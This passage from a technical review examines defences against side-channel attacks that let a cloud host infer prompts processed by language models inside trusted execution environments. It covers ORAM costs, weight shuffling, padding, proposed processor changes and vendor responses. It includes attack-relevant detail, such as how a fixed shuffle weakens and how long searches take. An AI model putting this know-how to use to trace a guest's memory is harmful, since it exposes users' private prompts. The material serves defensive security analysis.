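3. assigns the entry to a new random leaf;
4. writes entries from the stash back along the path.

The observer sees the program read a random path each time, even if it wants the same entry twice in a row. With four entries per bucket, each access reads

4 × (log₂ N + 1)

entries. For a table of 131,072 entries, that is 72, while a scan of the whole table would read all 131,072. Doubling the table adds only four more entries to each access.

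ORAM is harder to use inside a TEE because its theory assumes that nobody can observe the stash and the position map. In a TEE, both are in memory that the host can trace, so the program must also hide its accesses to them, which *TENNOR* calls double obliviousness. *LAORAM* (2021), which protects embedding tables during training, lists managing these two structures and the extra memory traffic as sources of ORAM's overhead.

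Lee and colleagues found that Circuit ORAM, a tree design that suits TEEs, made the Llama 3.1 tokenizer 19.3 times slower and increased the time to the first token of the answer by a factor of 3.1 on average. This delay is much longer than the few extra milliseconds that the test by Hornetz and colleagues suggested. The hardware may explain the difference, because Lee and colleagues used an H100, which processes a prompt so quickly that a slow tokenizer becomes the bottleneck.

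Their own design uses an older type, square-root ORAM. It reads only one entry from the main table per access, but it also scans a stash and reshuffles the whole table after about √N accesses. Tokenizer tables never change, so the server can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others are in use. The server also tokenizes the next part of a prompt while the GPU processes the previous part. With prompts of realistic length, three of the four models tested then produced their first token as quickly as they did without protection.

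ORAM works much less well for data that a model reads in bulk. The table below applies the formula to several steps of inference, with *N* rounded up to a power of two.

| Data | Entries needed | Entries in total | Entries a tree ORAM reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2's vocabulary, one lookup | 1 | 128,256 | 72 |
| Llama 2's embedding table, one token | 1 | 32,000 | 64 |
| Layer with 16,384 neurons, 1.48% of them active | 242 | 16,384 | 14,520 |
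| Selective attention layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 131,072-token conversation | 512 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Expert layer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one token | 6 | 64 | 168 |

For the attention layer, ORAM reads exactly as many entries as the layer would read if it used the whole cache. It must also write them back, so it is slower than reading everything. For the neuron layer, ORAM reads slightly fewer entries than a full read would, but writing them back removes that advantage. Dense attention already reads every entry, so ORAM would multiply its memory traffic without hiding anything new.

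Storage is another problem. A tree with *N* leaves has almost 2*N* buckets, so with four places per bucket, the tree takes up about eight times as much memory as the data. Llama 2 7B's 13 gigabytes of weights would need more than 100 gigabytes. *The Pyramid Scheme* (2017), which tested ORAM inside SGX, notes that the extra space limits how much data fits.

ORAM can save work by storing entries on the same path if the program will use them together. *LAORAM* does this for training, where the program can look ahead in its data. A server generating an answer can't look ahead, because the next token hasn't been chosen yet.

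A design made for one task can be much faster than general-purpose ORAM. *TENNOR* hides which neurons a sparse layer uses while training a classifier inside a TDX guest. It ran 13 to 470 times faster than a version built on Path ORAM, and cut one training run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. It saves work by processing the neurons in a fixed order and obliviously fetching the training examples for each one. The result may not carry over to text generation, because the classifiers had output layers with up to hundreds of thousands of neurons, and each pass in text generation has far fewer tokens to share the work. *TENNOR* does not claim that the program stays oblivious after compiler optimisation.

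### Reading everything or shuffling once

Reading everything is the simplest way to make a sparse model's memory accesses independent of the text. The slowdown depends on how much the server would otherwise have skipped. If it would have skipped inactive neurons, reading them can lose a twofold speed-up.

For experts, the cost in memory traffic falls as the server gets busier. Suppose each token picks six of 64 experts at random. The probability that none of *B* tokens picks a particular expert is

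(58/64)^B,

which is about 91% for one token and 4% for 32 tokens. A server that generates 32 answers together therefore already reads about 96% of the experts, and reading the rest adds little. Real routers don't choose at random, so the saving would differ in practice. The server would also have to hide how many tokens each expert processes, for example by giving every expert the same number of places and filling the empty ones with dummy tokens.

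Jo and colleagues suggest a defence with less overhead, which is to shuffle the weights in memory once so that the host doesn't know which page belongs to which neuron. The provider would also have to encrypt the shuffled model file so that the host couldn't read the new order from the disk.

A fixed shuffle gets weaker with every request the host observes. An attacker who can send prompts knows which neurons each prompt should activate, and can match them to the pages the guest uses. Even without sending prompts, the host could count how often the guest uses each page and compare the counts with the neurons' usual activation rates. Either way, the matches become more certain as the host collects more data. ORAM avoids this because it moves an entry after every access.

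Shuffling can still make an attack slower. In Hornetz and colleagues' six-hour search, locating one vocabulary entry revealed all the others on its page. If the server placed all 128,256 entries at random, the attacker would have to locate each one separately, taking about 15 days at the same speed. Testing 50 tokens at a time, as Hornetz and colleagues propose, could cut the search to roughly half a day. Restarting the tokenizer with a new shuffle every hour would be safer, but the published work doesn't test how often a server would need to do this.

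### Fixed-shape serving

None of these measures hides the length of a prompt or an answer. A server can partly hide these lengths by padding prompts, answers and batches with dummy data up to a few set sizes.

Take a prompt of 700 tokens that the server pads to 1,024. The matrix multiplications in the layers grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so they need 46% more computation. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so its share more than doubles:

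(1,024 × 1,025) / (700 × 701) ≈ 2.14.

At this length, attention scores and sums are only about 1% of the computation for a model the size of Llama 2 7B, so prefill as a whole needs about 47% more computation. This is far more than the overhead of confidential mode itself.

In return, the observer learns only that the prompt had between 513 and 1,024 tokens, if the next smaller size is 512. If every length from 1 to 1,024 was equally likely beforehand, the observer gets one bit of information from this padded length, instead of the 10 bits they would get from the exact length. The next table compares several sets of sizes under the same assumption.

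| Permitted lengths | A 700-token prompt becomes | Extra tokens, average over all prompts | Information revealed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 700 | None | 10 bits |
| Multiples of 128 | 768 | 12% | 3 bits |
| 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 | 1,024 | 34% | 1.75 bits |
| 1,024 only | 1,024 | 100% | 0 bits |

Real prompt lengths are not evenly distributed, so a provider would choose sizes to fit its own traffic. The leaked information also adds up over a conversation, because the server processes a new prompt at every turn.

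Padding answers takes more machine time. If the server rounds a 300-token answer up to 512, it runs 511 decode passes instead of 299, or 71% more. The user can read the answer as soon as it is complete, but the server can't give the resources it is using to anyone else until the dummy passes end. Rounding a batch of five conversations up to eight should add less time, since a decode pass reads the weights only once for the whole batch, but the three dummy conversations need their own cache entries. Many servers already round batch sizes up, because a CUDA graph works only for the batch size it was recorded with.

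The dummy data has to go through the same steps as real data. In FlashAttention, a 700-token prompt fills six tiles of 128 tokens, or eight after padding. If the software skips the last two tiles because they hold only padding, a host that can count the reads on a CPU learns that the prompt had between 641 and 768 tokens. The tokenizer needs padding too. Lee and colleagues observe that its number of table lookups depends mostly on a prompt's length in bytes, but partly on its content. In their tests, padding the number of lookups removed nearly all of the leak due to content. They propose grouping requests by length to obscure the number of bytes.

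Fixed shapes hide lengths but not which experts or cache entries a model selects, so they work best alongside dense computation or another way of hiding addresses.

### Changes to processors and firmware

Developers have to apply all these measures to their own software. Hornetz and colleagues also propose three changes that would protect a TDX guest without changing the model, but they didn't test any of them.

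The first defence is to restrict page blocking. A guest could declare that the host may not block or remap some of its pages, or the TDX module could offer a setting that turns blocking off. This would stop SEPTrace and the page tracing that Jo and colleagues used to watch neurons. It would not stop attacks that use the cache, disk requests or probes on the memory bus. It would also make it harder for providers to move running guests between machines. A forum post, *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, suggests fixing each guest's maximum memory in advance, so that the host never needs to take memory from one guest to give to another.

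The second proposal is to separate cache lines by encryption key. If the cache included the key number in its labels, the host's and guest's copies of a line could stay in the cache together, and the evictions that Load+Probe and TSX-Probe detect would disappear. Prime+Probe would still work because the host and guest would still compete for space in the same cache sets. The change would also require new processors.

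The third defence is to detect attacks from inside the guest. Tracing causes many extra page faults and cache misses, which a monitoring program could detect through the processor's performance counters. TDX lets a guest use these counters, so customers could try this on current hardware.

The monitor would be most likely to detect an attack while the attacker is still preparing. The search for the tokenizer's tables made inference about ten times slower for hours. Reading a prompt afterwards takes a fraction of a second, so an alarm at that point might come too late. The attack on neurons would be harder to notice because it slows inference by only about as much as TDX itself does. A probe on the memory bus can leave no trace in the counters.

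The monitor also needs a sensible response to an alarm. Restarting the tokenizer would force the attacker to begin the search again. If every alarm shut the service down, a malicious host or a run of unusual but harmless traffic could take it offline.

The forum post proposes a more direct warning called TDExit-Notify, modelled on the AEX-Notify feature of SGX. After each interruption, a routine in the guest could read every page of a sensitive table, so the host would see the same faults whichever part of the table the program was using. Llama 3.2's vocabulary takes up about 9 megabytes, which a processor can read in around a millisecond. Reading 13 gigabytes of weights each time would take far too long. Only Intel could add the feature, because the TDX module must carry Intel's signature.

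| Change | Would stop | Would miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict page blocking | Page tracing on TDX | Cache attacks, disk requests, memory-bus probes | Proposed |
| Separate cache lines by key | Load+Probe, TSX-Probe | Page tracing, Prime+Probe, memory-bus probes | Proposed; needs new processors |
| Detect unusual faults and cache misses | Long searches, if the guest reacts | Brief or slow attacks, memory-bus probes | Counters available; no test on these attacks |
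| TDExit-Notify | Page tracing of small tables | Large tables, attacks that don't interrupt the guest | Proposed; AEX-Notify exists for SGX |

### What hardware vendors promise

Intel did not announce any of these changes in its April 2026 reply to Hornetz and colleagues. AMD's reply, in May 2026, recommends using constant-time algorithms and avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD's other main contributions are the two Zen 5 features that hide ciphertext and protect performance counters. NVIDIA restricts GPU timers and profiling, which Asad and Grunseid describe as a deliberate measure against leaks, but these restrictions don't affect what the host sees on the CPU.

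Intel does fix flaws that break the guarantees it makes. Google and Intel jointly tested TDX in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one vulnerability that let the host take over a guest completely and four that leaked the TDX module's memory, all of which Intel fixed. In August 2026, Intel released further firmware updates for the module, for vulnerabilities rated "high" overall (Intel, 2026).

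Google's 2023 review of TDX listed blocking private pages as a way to observe a guest, and Hornetz and colleagues could still use this method on version 2.0 of the TDX module. According to SecurityWeek, Intel rated the single-stepping flaw from *TDXdown* as low severity and said it posed "very little risk in real world environments". Intel also confirmed in its 2025 announcement on *TEE.fail* that physical attacks on the memory bus remain outside its guarantees.

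There are good reasons for this division of responsibility. A cloud provider has to schedule guests, move them and share caches between them, any of which can reveal something about what a guest does. Developers can find out which addresses depend on a secret, information the processor lacks. A fix in the program also works on every processor, including those without a TEE. Intel (2024) similarly said that the weaknesses in the cryptographic libraries *TDXdown* attacked were independent of TDX and might be exploitable elsewhere. The two attacks on embedding tables support this argument because they recovered text on ordinary computers.

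The argument is strongest for cryptography, where experts can rewrite a small routine once for everyone. A language-model server is much larger and changes constantly, and many of its memory accesses depend on the text because that makes it faster. Hornetz and colleagues add that developers lack practical tools for finding such leaks. Vendors can reasonably ask developers to protect a tokenizer table, but developers can't give a guest control over page blocking, separate its cache lines from the host's or turn on AMD's ciphertext hiding.

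### What the AI companies say

Hornetz and colleagues notified six AI companies in November 2025, but the notification doesn't show that any particular service was vulnerable. The companies use confidential computing in different ways. Hornetz and colleagues describe Meta's private processing for WhatsApp, Microsoft's confidential virtual machines with H100s, and Anthropic's work on trusted loaders for confidential inference. OpenAI has proposed trusted hardware for advanced AI, and Apple runs a service called Private Cloud Compute. A customer would still need to know whether each service hides its tokenizer and embedding lookups.

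Google's position is the clearest, partly because several of its employees helped write the TDXRay paper. Daniel Moghimi also co-wrote Google's assessment of TDX, which acknowledges the known risk of side channels but excludes attacks on memory-access patterns from its scope. Swidowski and colleagues write that customers must decide whether a confidential environment is trustworthy enough for their work.

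A May 2026 Google post, quoted by sysdesign-wiki, cites TDXRay as an example of the side-channel flaws that researchers "regularly discover" in TEEs. Google's design for collecting statistics from many users therefore adds cryptography, so that privacy doesn't depend on the TEE alone. Adding such protection is much harder for a chatbot, which has to process each user's full prompt. Homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on a prompt without decrypting it, but Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times ordinary computation.
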